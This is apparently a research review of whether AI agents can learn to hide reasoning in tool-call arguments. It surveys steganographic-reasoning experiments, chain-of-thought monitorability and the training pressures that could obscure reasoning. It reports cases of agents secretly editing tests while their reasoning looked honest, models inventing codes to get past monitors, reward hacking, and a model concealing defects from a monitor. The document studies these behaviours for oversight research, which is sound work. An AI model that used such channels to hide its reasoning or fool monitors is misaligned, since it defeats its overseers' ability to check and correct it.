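Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. Steganographic reasoning, where it succeeded, took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Size did not obviously help. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, was still near chance at steganographic reasoning when its run ended, though the run was only twice as long as it had needed to learn messaging.

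The skill also appeared abruptly. On the running total, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did not get any nine-step sequence entirely right until training step 4,300. It stayed below 10 per cent until roughly step 9,500, then passed 90 per cent within about 900 more steps. A developer who tested for the skill at intervals might find no sign of it for most of a training run.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how much the model must do in a single pass through its layers. Messaging requires it to encode a value while writing ordinary text. Encoded reasoning requires it to decode, calculate and encode, with nothing else to write. Combining the two requires it to do all of this at once. They offer this as a hypothesis because they did not design their experiments to test it.

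### Testing whether the hidden values do any work

A model can encode a correct series of values without using any of them, because it might compute each one directly from the prompt. This is especially possible for the light switch and the running total, which a transformer can in principle compute in parallel. To test for this, Schulz and colleagues used error injection: they took an answer from a trained model, changed one hidden value, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The error should carry through to the later values if the model relies on its own text, but those values should be correct if it recalculates them from the prompt.

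After fine-tuning on the running total, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could redo about three or four steps silently and relied on its text beyond them. When the error was in the first position, only 2.5 per cent of later values followed it. The share was 45 per cent for an error in the fourth position and 80 to 95 per cent for errors after that. Three or four steps is also about as far as any model got under prompting or reinforcement learning in ordinary text.

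Two models with the same training could end up using different methods. On the running total, Inkling-Small followed the error in 53 per cent of later values and returned to the correct values in 24 per cent. Nemotron-3-Super did so in 28 and 43 per cent, which means that much of its apparently hidden reasoning happened in the activations. One weakness of the test is that the model would rarely write the corrupted answer itself. The test shows which source the model follows when the text and the silent calculation disagree, but it can't show how much each contributes when they agree.

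An earlier positive result shows why such checks are needed. In 2025 Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could send steganographic messages. They also reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing direction slightly better when told to hide its reasoning in subtle features of its text, with accuracy of about 75.5 per cent against 72.1 without the hidden text. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the encoding instructions also restated the tracking task, which the baseline prompt did not. Adding the restatement to the baseline, without any encoding, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models.

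With one of the two encodings, two models still did better than the improved baseline, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But the text of those answers contained the supposed hidden values no more often than expected by chance, and answers with better encodings were no more likely to be correct, so the gain did not come from the encoding itself. Perhaps the instruction led the models to take the task one move at a time.

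### The packing task

The results were very different when the main task was a packing puzzle. The model had to fill a bag with items of given weight and value by trying a list of random combinations and keeping the best one that fitted. It recorded each step of the side task by including or leaving out a particular item in that trial. It was free to do either because the puzzle did not constrain which combinations to try.

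When prompted, GPT-5.5 tracked the light switch through 24 instructions and encoded every value correctly. Its final answers were right 92 per cent of the time, against a no-CoT baseline of 46 per cent, no better than chance. The other eight models Schulz and colleagues tested all declined to chance accuracy before the end. In theory, a transformer can solve this task in one pass, but GPT-5.5 evidently couldn't at this length, so the text must have helped.

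With a reward for each correctly encoded value, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100 per cent in about 20 training steps on a nine-step version. The same model had failed for 760 steps with ordinary text.

An outcome reward can teach a large model to reason through a hidden channel. The most worrying run rewarded only the final answer to the side task. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 steps, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 per cent by step 30, after fewer than 2,000 attempts. Its hidden intermediate values also became fully accurate, although nothing rewarded them. In error-injection tests on the two reinforcement-learning runs that succeeded with the packing puzzle, the models carried the error into 84 and 71 per cent of the later values, wherever it was injected.

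Training taught the model to use a code it had already been given, so the experiment did not show a model inventing such a channel. The prompt contained an instruction to run the side calculation, an explanation of the encoding and a worked example. The model had no chain of thought in which to do the work openly. Its reward also depended on the answer to the hidden calculation, whereas an ordinary agent's reward depends on doing the user's task.

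The result was also not well hidden. The monitor's score averaged 5.2 over the outcome-reward run and had fallen to about 4 when training stopped, which was still too high for the text to count as covert. The reward formula penalized suspicion only weakly. The highest possible score would have halved the reward, and a score of 5.2 reduced it by less than a quarter. The score was still falling at the end, so longer training might have hidden the text better. In the run with a reward for every value, the score had dropped to 1.2.

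### How far tool calls resemble the packing task

Schulz and colleagues think the packing puzzle is easy because the model has no main-task work to do when it writes a hidden value. The result limit in the running example is similar, because the model may have already settled the search text and folder when it writes the limit, and any number from 10 to 50 will do. The field's name also marks where the number is, so the model can find it at a later step more easily than an unusual word in a paragraph. An agent also makes the same kind of call repeatedly, just as the puzzle solver writes one trial after another.

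The resemblance is weaker in other respects. The puzzle called for random trials, so a reader would expect the choices to look random. A coding agent usually sets the same limit every time, so varying it would look unusual compared with its earlier calls. The puzzle's nine or 24 trials were also listed together in a single answer, one for each step of the calculation. An agent's tool calls may have thousands of tokens of search results between them, and the agent can't know how many calls it will make or what they will return.

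An agent planning something it wanted to conceal would also need a larger hidden state, because it would have to keep track of goals, obstacles and partial results. A switch has only two positions, and a packing choice needs to carry only one bit. A call has room for several bits, but nobody has shown a model updating a state of that complexity in hidden form. Longer arguments such as code comments have more room, but a comment has to make sense, which makes it closer to the ordinary text in which models did badly.

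The packing result therefore applies best to a narrow part of an agent's output, namely short fields with many acceptable values in calls the agent repeats often. Variable names match this description less well than Schulz and colleagues suggest. A programmer has some freedom in choosing them, but a good name describes what the variable holds, and the model has to keep using the same name.

Tool arguments can hold a chain of thought that anyone can read. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a way to do this with models whose built-in reasoning is turned off. The client gives the model a tool described as a scratchpad and forces the model to call it first. The tool computes nothing and returns only an acknowledgement, but what the model wrote there stays in the conversation, so the model can use it for the rest of the task.

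### What notes do for an agent that doesn't reason

An agent that can reason in a chain of thought has little need to hide reasoning in its tool calls. The channel would matter more if the agent wrote no reasoning between calls, as in some harnesses, and had to rely on the contents of its earlier calls. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how well agents perform under those conditions when the notes in their earlier calls are in plain English.

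In one experiment, an agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. From time to time, a background job toggled one file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The whole history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out which files were locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, even if the harness deleted the earlier reasoning each time.

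Agents that could not reason afresh did better when their earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions for each of two models and had the models choose a command without reasoning first. Keeping the earlier reasoning cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the improvement came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files with the earlier reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without it.

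The notes failed once they were out of date. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly said a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant it was now locked. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with the notes and in 10 without them. It read the old value but did not apply the one change that followed. Fresh reasoning made both models' commands respond much more to the announcement, though Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases.

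This failure shows the gap between messaging and reasoning, even with nothing hidden. The note was legible, and the update was a single switch from unlocked to locked. An agent that stored its state in a code would also have to decode it. The models have only eight or nine billion parameters and had no training on this task. Larger or specially trained models may do better, as the outcome-reward run on the packing puzzle suggests.

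### Reasoning that leaves no trace in the text

Models can also do useful work without writing any of it down, and recent models do more of this than older ones. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*) inserted "filler tokens", such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on nested arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. Several of the 13 models tested gained nothing on one or both tasks.

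Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it adds no written intermediate results. The theorem of He and colleagues therefore still applies, and filler can't let a model compute more than a shallow circuit can. Extra computation may not fully explain the gain from filler, because in one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on another model, the gain remained when the filler could not use any information from the question.

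They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hidden rule to answer "N/A" in the multiplication task whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent without harming its multiplication. The rule is very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers are, and filler did not significantly improve success on two harder rules. But no monitor could have found this calculation in the text, and rewriting the text into a standard form would not have removed it. A tool call contains a lot of fixed wording, such as field names and brackets, that might serve as filler, though the experiment did not include tool calls.

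Baherwani and colleagues then tried to produce hidden reasoning that would pass through text. They gave Qwen3-235B two questions and used reinforcement learning to encourage it to work on the second question in its reasoning about the first, but it never did. With one reward, it wrote empty reasoning about the first question and still answered the second correctly 96.5 per cent of the time. Deleting that reasoning lowered the score by about two points, but replacing it with a single random token restored the score, so its content had not helped. With another reward, which favoured a short second section, the model padded the first section.

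In one run, where the reward favoured reasoning that would mislead another model, Qwen3-235B learned to use a small private signal. It gave the correct answer early, wrote a word such as "wait", and continued with a false argument. It then used that word to find the correct answer again. The word only marked a stored result and involved no hidden calculation, but the model discovered the trick by itself, which the packing experiment did not show.

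### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into view

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitors have an advantage on hard tasks, because a model that needs its chain of thought has to expose its reasoning there. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) recounts that Emmons and colleagues chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then tested whether the models could keep a monitor from noticing what it was looking for and still succeed. The models struggled to do both.

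The theory supports half of this argument. Long calculations in which each step depends on earlier ones must pass through text, but that text need not be legible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning a model to compute steganographically would eventually succeed. Schulz and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this for simple tasks, though the difficulty varies greatly between models.

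How much a model can compute between one written token and the next depends on its design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this as "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a closely related measure and find that no open-weight model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years. Under their definition, an agent that makes 200 calls and stores its notes as text has no more opaque depth than a single pass through its model.

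That definition counts text as a readable bottleneck even if training has made it hard to understand. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that developers could calculate the measure before training. A low figure therefore means that long reasoning has to go through text, but people may or may not be able to follow that text in a tool call. They also note that a model with low depth could learn skills by imitating one with high depth, and consider steganography an especially concerning example.

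*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model can do much more than its predecessor without any chain of thought, and has more control over what it writes when it uses one. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, but that greater depth may have contributed. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors if instructed to. It has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If models keep getting better at silent reasoning, more tasks will fall into that group, and an agent will be able to do more calculation between tool calls without hiding anything in them.

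## Training pressures that could move reasoning into tool calls

How strongly reinforcement learning pushes an agent to reason in its tool calls depends on what the developer rewards and penalises, and on what the harness deletes. Most experiments on these pressures have measured their effect on the chain of thought, so conclusions about tool-call arguments are largely inferred from those results.

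### How one reward reaches every token

DeepSeek's method of scoring each attempt against its group is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for training agents. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) sets out how it works when each attempt contains many tool calls. Attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version of GRPO, its advantage is

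Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

where R̄ is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Leaving aside the limits on how far one update can go, training then changes the model's weights in the direction

(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | all the text before it)

Here yᵢₜ is the t-th token the model wrote in attempt i, π is the probability the model gave that token, and N is the number of tokens in the whole group. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the token more probable. The same advantage multiplies this term for every token in the attempt. The sum leaves out text that a tool returned, although that text affects the probabilities because the model reads it. The tokens of the model's own tool calls are included and treated the same way as its reasoning tokens.

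Suppose the coding agent in the running example makes eight attempts at one bug and fixes it in four. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The agent's first search had a limit of 20 in six attempts and 37 in the other two. If the limit made no difference, the advantages of the two attempts with 37 would cancel on average. But suppose the 37 led a later step to the right module, and both attempts succeeded. The advantages then total +2 for 37 and −2 for 20, which had two successes and four failures, so the agent becomes more likely to write 37 in that situation.

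More generally, the average push on option k is

pₖ × (average advantage of the attempts that chose k)

where pₖ is the probability of choosing k, and the push acts on the score from which the model computes that probability. In the example, this is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for a limit of 37 and 0.75 × (−1/3) = −0.25 for a limit of 20. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone, including the model, meant the number to carry information.

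The formula also shows why a code might never get started. Training barely reinforces an option that the agent almost never tries, however useful it would be. A code must also be both written and read. A later step gains nothing by reading limits that were picked at random, and the choice of limit cannot affect success if later steps ignore it. In either case, the average advantage is the same for every limit, so training needs at least a weak association to strengthen, from pretraining or from chance. Schulz and colleagues removed this obstacle by explaining the code in the prompt, so their large model could learn to use it from an outcome reward alone.

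Easy and impossible tasks contribute no pressure. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that every advantage is zero when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. An agent would therefore learn such a code only on tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which are also the tasks where an extra intermediate result is most likely to matter.

### Credit that misses the useful part

Because all the steps in an attempt share one reward, training makes harmful steps in successful attempts more likely and useful steps in failed attempts less likely. Tool calls as a group can lose credit even when most attempts succeed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* proves that, in the version of GRPO it studies, this happens exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Failed attempts did contain more of these tokens per turn during training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct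 on mathematics problems. The model kept using tools about as often, but a falling share of its calls ran successfully.

This negative credit would do little to prevent codes in tool calls. The agent can still learn to prefer a limit of 37 to one of 20 if attempts with 37 receive higher credit, even when the credit for both is negative. The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* raises the advantage of every tool-call token in a group by the same amount, which leaves those differences unchanged. It also stores calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce their text, including the free choices.

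Assigning credit more precisely would not necessarily remove the pressure either. *TACO* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) trains an agent that writes code to crop or transform an image before answering a question about it. Under ordinary GRPO, code that appears alongside a correct answer becomes more likely even if it did nothing. *TACO* instead compares the answer the model gives before the code runs with the one it gives after reasoning about the result, and credits the call for the difference.

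If the model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning before the call, that conclusion improves both answers equally and adds nothing to the call's credit. But the code is already in the context when the model gives the second answer, so a conclusion that first appears in the code, perhaps as a comment, could improve only that answer and raise the call's credit. The method measures whether the call and what followed it helped, but it does not distinguish help from the tool's output from help from the words of the call. Feng and colleagues examine an exploit in which the model writes a conclusion early in its reasoning, not in the code, so this possibility remains a prediction.

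### Outcome rewards

Training on an outcome reward should lead agents to put useful information in tool-call arguments when later steps can use it. The reward doesn't favor hiding that information, since a plain note is as useful as a coded one. A plain note is also easier to learn, because the model has read a great deal of ordinary language.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, if the amount of computation stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. If so, it would favour a habit of leaving notes in tool calls, which would be useful almost anywhere, over a code for the eight modules of one project.

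An outcome reward can, however, lead a model to do something different from what it writes in its reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had rated equally, and the reward favoured Gemini's response over Claude's. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some of the tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

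By the end of training with the wrong reward, which did not grade the reasoning, the models showed the rewarded behaviour in at least 93 per cent of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59 per cent on the coding task. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18 per cent of these cases on average. On the first task, models wrote answers up to three times the length limit while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

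Shared credit is a plausible explanation. The advantage acts directly on the tokens of the answer, so training can produce habits in the answer that the reasoning never mentions. It could do the same in the arguments of a tool call. But writing too much requires no hidden calculation, and the experiment gives no evidence that the models had moved their reasoning into their answers. The failure was partly reversible. Yan and Hewitt had another model infer from samples what the reward favoured, then put its description in the prompt during training. This raised their two measures of monitorability by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points.

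Outcome rewards may also bring a model's reasoning into line with its behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can do this without anyone aiming for it. Which effect prevails may depend on the quality of the check, since Yan and Hewitt deliberately chose rewards that conflicted with the task.

### Penalties on the chain of thought

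A developer who sees a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought may want to penalise it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In their experiment, the penalised agent's reasoning read like an honest search for a bug while its tool call disabled a test.

Baker and colleagues gave the agent small codebases with failing tests and rewarded it if all the tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one when they reversed those edits. Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It was also open about the cheating in its reasoning. GPT-4o, which read only that reasoning, caught almost all the cheating from about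 halfway through training.

In a second run, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor outside training to reject solutions, letting each agent try up to 32 times. Among the solutions that got past the monitor, cheating by the penalised agent began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training, while cheating by the first agent stayed low.

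This experiment doesn't show where the reasoning went. Editing a test takes little planning, so the agent could have made that decision in its activations. It wrote a code comment about adjusting the test's expectation, but one comment isn't enough to show that reasoning had moved into a tool call, since programmers often explain their edits and the unpenalised agent may have written similar comments.

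Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, showed that penalised reasoning can stay in the text in another form. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to follow a coin through a series of flips. Each clue revealed only whether the coin had landed on the same side as before, so the task resembles the light switch. The reward was

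r = r_task − p_CoT

where r_task rewarded a correct answer and p_CoT penalised words the model would normally need, such as "Heads" and "Tails". In the successful runs, the model replaced the two words with a pair of letters. No prompt had suggested a code, and different runs settled on different letters.

To test whether the model used the letters, Skaf and colleagues forced its reasoning to begin with one of them regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy dropped from 98 per cent to 55 or 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the model continued from a starting position that was wrong half the time. When they forced the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. The model was therefore using the letters in place of the banned words.

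In a multiplication task, the same model replaced the banned multiplication sign with a word, then with another symbol. After the experimenters banned about 70 alternatives, it used a look-alike character they had missed. In a third task, which penalised the names of characters in short stories, a model learned to replace names, including names that did not appear in training.

The monitor in these experiments only searched for banned strings, and a person could have followed the reasoning easily. The reasoning would not count as steganographic under Schulz and colleagues' definition, because the text did not appear to be about something else. The code matters because training produced it without instructions and the model relied on it, which shows that getting a code started is not always very difficult. The letters had an advantage over a search limit, though, because they replaced words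 that the model was already writing and reading as part of its reasoning, so half of the code was already in place.

A penalty on the chain of thought should make a model more likely to reason in its tool calls. If a sentence reduces the reward when it appears in the chain of thought but not when it appears in an argument, and the model can read it later in either place, then attempts that put it in the argument will score higher. Neither experiment tested this. Skaf and colleagues' models had no tools, and Baker and colleagues measured what disappeared from the reasoning but not what appeared in the calls. The multiplication task suggests that a model would move to the nearest available substitute, which for a coding agent is more likely to be a readable comment than a message encoded in the order of a call's arguments.

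Later work has found the same loss of monitorability in other settings. Yan and Hewitt list several studies in which pressure from a monitor obscured the reasoning, and one, by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a conflict between the rewards for reasoning and output did so. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26 per cent more common, while words related to cheating became 61 per cent less common. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the reasoning, such words remained about as common as before.

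### Accidental grading

Developers have also graded chains of thought by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects three cases from Anthropic's own risk reports and system cards. In the largest, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The third case, involving Claude Opus 4, seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid grading the chain of thought.

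According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment below the article, the largest error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If that is right, some of the pressure fell on agents that were using tools, and their reasoning could have moved into the tool calls. Redwood gives no evidence that this happened. Its criticism is mainly about process, and it estimates that an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the largest error.

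OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading the reasoning of models that include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The harm may depend on how much of the training the error affects and on how the reward uses the reasoning. A reward with access to the reasoning may depend on it very little, whereas the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment judged only the reasoning.

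### Grading outputs

Training can influence a model's chain of thought even if the developer doesn't reward or penalize it directly. Baker and colleagues warned that training a model to give acceptable answers could affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. In 2025, Drori and colleagues reported experiments confirming this concern and described two ways it can happen.

Penalising cheats in a model's output can also make its reasoning look harmless, in two ways. The first is generalisation, in which a model that learns to make its outputs look harmless comes to write harmless-looking reasoning as well. The second is credit assignment. Reasoning that mentions a cheat makes the cheat more likely to appear in the output, where it is penalised, while harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede harmless-looking output. Because the reasoning and the output share one advantage,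 training strengthens the harmless-looking reasoning along with the output.

One of Redwood's researchers suspects that this matters more for Anthropic's models than the accidents do. The researcher's informed guess is that these models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes reason in the output. Any grading of the output then acts directly on that reasoning. An agent's tool calls are part of its output, so the guess applies to them too.

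For tool-call arguments, the prediction depends on what the grader can recognise. An agent would lose reward for a code comment that describes a cheat, but not for an unusual limit on search results. Grading the calls for suspicious content should therefore remove readable notes about misbehaviour first. Some agents would stop misbehaving. Others might plan in their activations, or store useful information in details that the grader ignores. Baker and colleagues' result makes it plausible that the readable notes would disappear while some of the misbehaviour remained, but it cannot show which of these two methods a model would adopt.

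### Limits on the length of reasoning

Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to penalise long chains of thought. Baker and colleagues warned that this could lead models to do more of their reasoning in their activations. There is some evidence that shorter reasoning can be harder to monitor, at least in a model made to show the effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable when training compressed it. They partly restored its monitorability by rewarding reasoning that was informative about the output.

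The effect of a token limit on tool calls depends on which tokens it counts. If it counts only the chain of thought, agents can avoid it by moving reasoning into tool arguments, so they should begin to write longer comments and more elaborate search strings. If it counts every token, comments get shorter too, but agents can still vary many details of a call without making it longer. For example, `limit=37` is about as long as `limit=20`, and reordering four arguments adds nothing. A strict limit on all tokens would therefore favour encoding information in these details over writing readable notes, if the agent could learn to do so.

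In the closest test, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning about a second question short. The only effect was padding in its reasoning about the first. However, the reasoning about both questions was in one chain of thought, and the model never had to carry a result from one tool call to the next.

### Harnesses that delete reasoning

If a harness deletes old reasoning but keeps tool calls, an intermediate result in the reasoning can help the agent only until it is deleted, while the same result in a tool call's argument can help at every later step. If the harness also deletes reasoning during training, attempts in which the agent left useful information in its calls will succeed more often, and GRPO will make such calls more common. Of all the pressures, this one gives the clearest reason to expect more reasoning in arguments, and it does not require a penalty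 on the chain of thought.

The agent has no reason to hide the information, though, because a plain comment such as "the fault is probably in module 5" would survive the deletion as well as any code would. The first sign of this pressure should therefore be an increase in plain notes. Hidden notes would become likely only if something else discouraged plain ones, such as a grader that penalised unnecessary comments.

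This pressure also depends on when the harness deletes reasoning. DeepSeek's rule deletes it only when the user sends a new message, so a training task with one user message would not create the pressure, however many tool calls the agent made. A harness that deleted reasoning whenever the context passed a certain size would create the pressure only on long tasks.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* and Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggest that such notes would be useful, but both examined how agents use existing notes. Measuring the pressure itself would require training matching agents under both kinds of harness and comparing what ends up in their calls. Baker, Skaf, and Yan and Hewitt varied the reward in their experiments but did not vary the harness's rule for what to keep.

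### Why arguments are always under optimisation

Developers can choose not to optimise the chain of thought directly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, restates the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI kept this policy after it accidentally graded chains of thought. Baker and colleagues had argued for the same approach even if it reduced performance, a loss they called a "monitorability tax".

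No developer could make the same commitment about tool calls. An agent affects the world through its actions, so the reward has to depend on them. Searching the wrong folder should make an attempt more likely to fail, and a developer who wants to prevent destructive commands has to penalise them. Even a reward based only on the outcome applies to every token of every call. Grading for safety or style adds direct pressure on how the calls look.

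Policy therefore protects the chain of thought, however imperfectly, but not the tool-call arguments. This matters most when a developer uses the same kind of check for training and for monitoring. If training penalised every call that a monitor flagged, the agent would learn to avoid flags, either by behaving better or by writing calls that look better. The developer could not easily tell which had happened from a later audit with the same monitor.

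The way developers repair training environments can also slightly favour behaviour that a monitor misses. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to decide which loopholes to investigate and fix, so training could continue to reward the agent for exploiting those the monitor missed. They found no evidence that this changed the agent's behaviour, and expected the pressure to be slight. If developers chose which loopholes to fix by reviewing tool calls, training would similarly favour whatever the reviewers missed.

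The loss would be greater if the reasoning also stopped being informative. When Baker and colleagues compared monitors on two widespread cheats, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught 95 per cent of cases, while one with access to only the actions caught 60 per cent. Both cheats were simple enough to find with a text search, and the agent had not learned to disguise them.

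Optimisation also constrains what an agent writes in tool-call arguments. A wrong file path breaks the call, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model discourages unusual habits. A grader for code style would push the agent towards standard formatting and leave it fewer free choices. Continuous optimisation gives a hidden code more chances to develop if it is useful, but in many arguments the easiest way to earn the reward is to write exactly what the task requires.

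### How well models can control their reasoning

Hidden reasoning requires a model to shape its text deliberately, or at least reliably, and models have been poor at this in the chain of thought. OpenAI's March study measured "controllability", the share of cases in which a model followed an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. OpenAI combined these instructions with problems from existing tests to make more than 13,000 tasks, some of which involved calling tools or repairing software.

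The leading models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. Telling them someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when a model reasoned for longer. The controllability of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

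OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily teaches models to disguise their written reasoning. It also suggests another drawback of length limits, since models had more control over short reasoning than over long reasoning.

The study's results are less reassuring about tool calls. Agents have to write those in exact formats, with the right field names and valid values, and training rewards them for doing so. A model that cannot keep its reasoning in lowercase may have no trouble setting a search limit to a particular number. The study also measured whether models could follow instructions, so a low score doesn't rule out behavior that arises from reward without any instruction, as the letters did in Skaf and colleagues' experiment.

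However, Cheng says that the leading model Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it was released because OpenAI's test did not yet exist.

By November 2026, OpenAI had become more pessimistic, expecting models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can both increase controllability. It also finds that models can do more without a chain of thought if they predict text better before reinforcement learning or have certain design changes. OpenAI calls controllability and ability without a chain of thought imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

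The two findings about reinforcement learning are compatible. The tenfold fall occurred in one small model trained on mathematics, and the later finding is only that reinforcement learning can raise control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. A mathematics reward does not depend on the style of a model's reasoning, while training on varied instructions might teach a model to control its output, and that skill might carry over to its reasoning.

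A new agent trained on an older agent's transcripts learns to write the older agent's tool calls and to continue from them. It would also learn any association between a free choice in those calls and a later step, without having to discover it by chance. Redwood raises a similar concern that a model starting from an affected model's chains of thought could inherit some of their obscurity.

Training text can teach a model to obscure its reasoning without giving examples. The paper version of *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a model that Haskins and colleagues created by training GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents. Some documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Others described a monitor that would read the model's reasoning, and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor detected the concealment. None of the documents showed disguised reasoning, and training did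 not reward or penalise the chain of thought. The model still denied the defect in 55.6 per cent of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught only 39.5 per cent of those denials.

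## Reasoning that has been found in real tool calls

Agents often reason in the arguments of their tool calls because a developer has given them a place to do so. Such cases are weak evidence about whether training moves reasoning out of the chain of thought. Unrequested reasoning in a call would be better evidence, and there are a few accounts of it. Agents have also written text in their calls that seems meant to mislead whoever checks the work. Those cases need separate treatment because misleading text may not contain any reasoning.

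### Tools made for thinking

In March 2025, Anthropic published the design of a tool called "think" that does nothing. *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025) gives a definition with a single argument, "thought". According to the definition, a call only adds the thought to a log, and the model should use the tool for complex reasoning or when it needs "some cache memory". The design therefore openly gives the model an argument to use as working memory.

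Anthropic meant the tool for long series of calls, where tool results give the model information it did not have at the start. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on airline tasks from 37 to 57 per cent when the prompt also gave examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as the model's built-in reasoning, so much of the gain came from the examples. On easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3 to 81.2 per cent.

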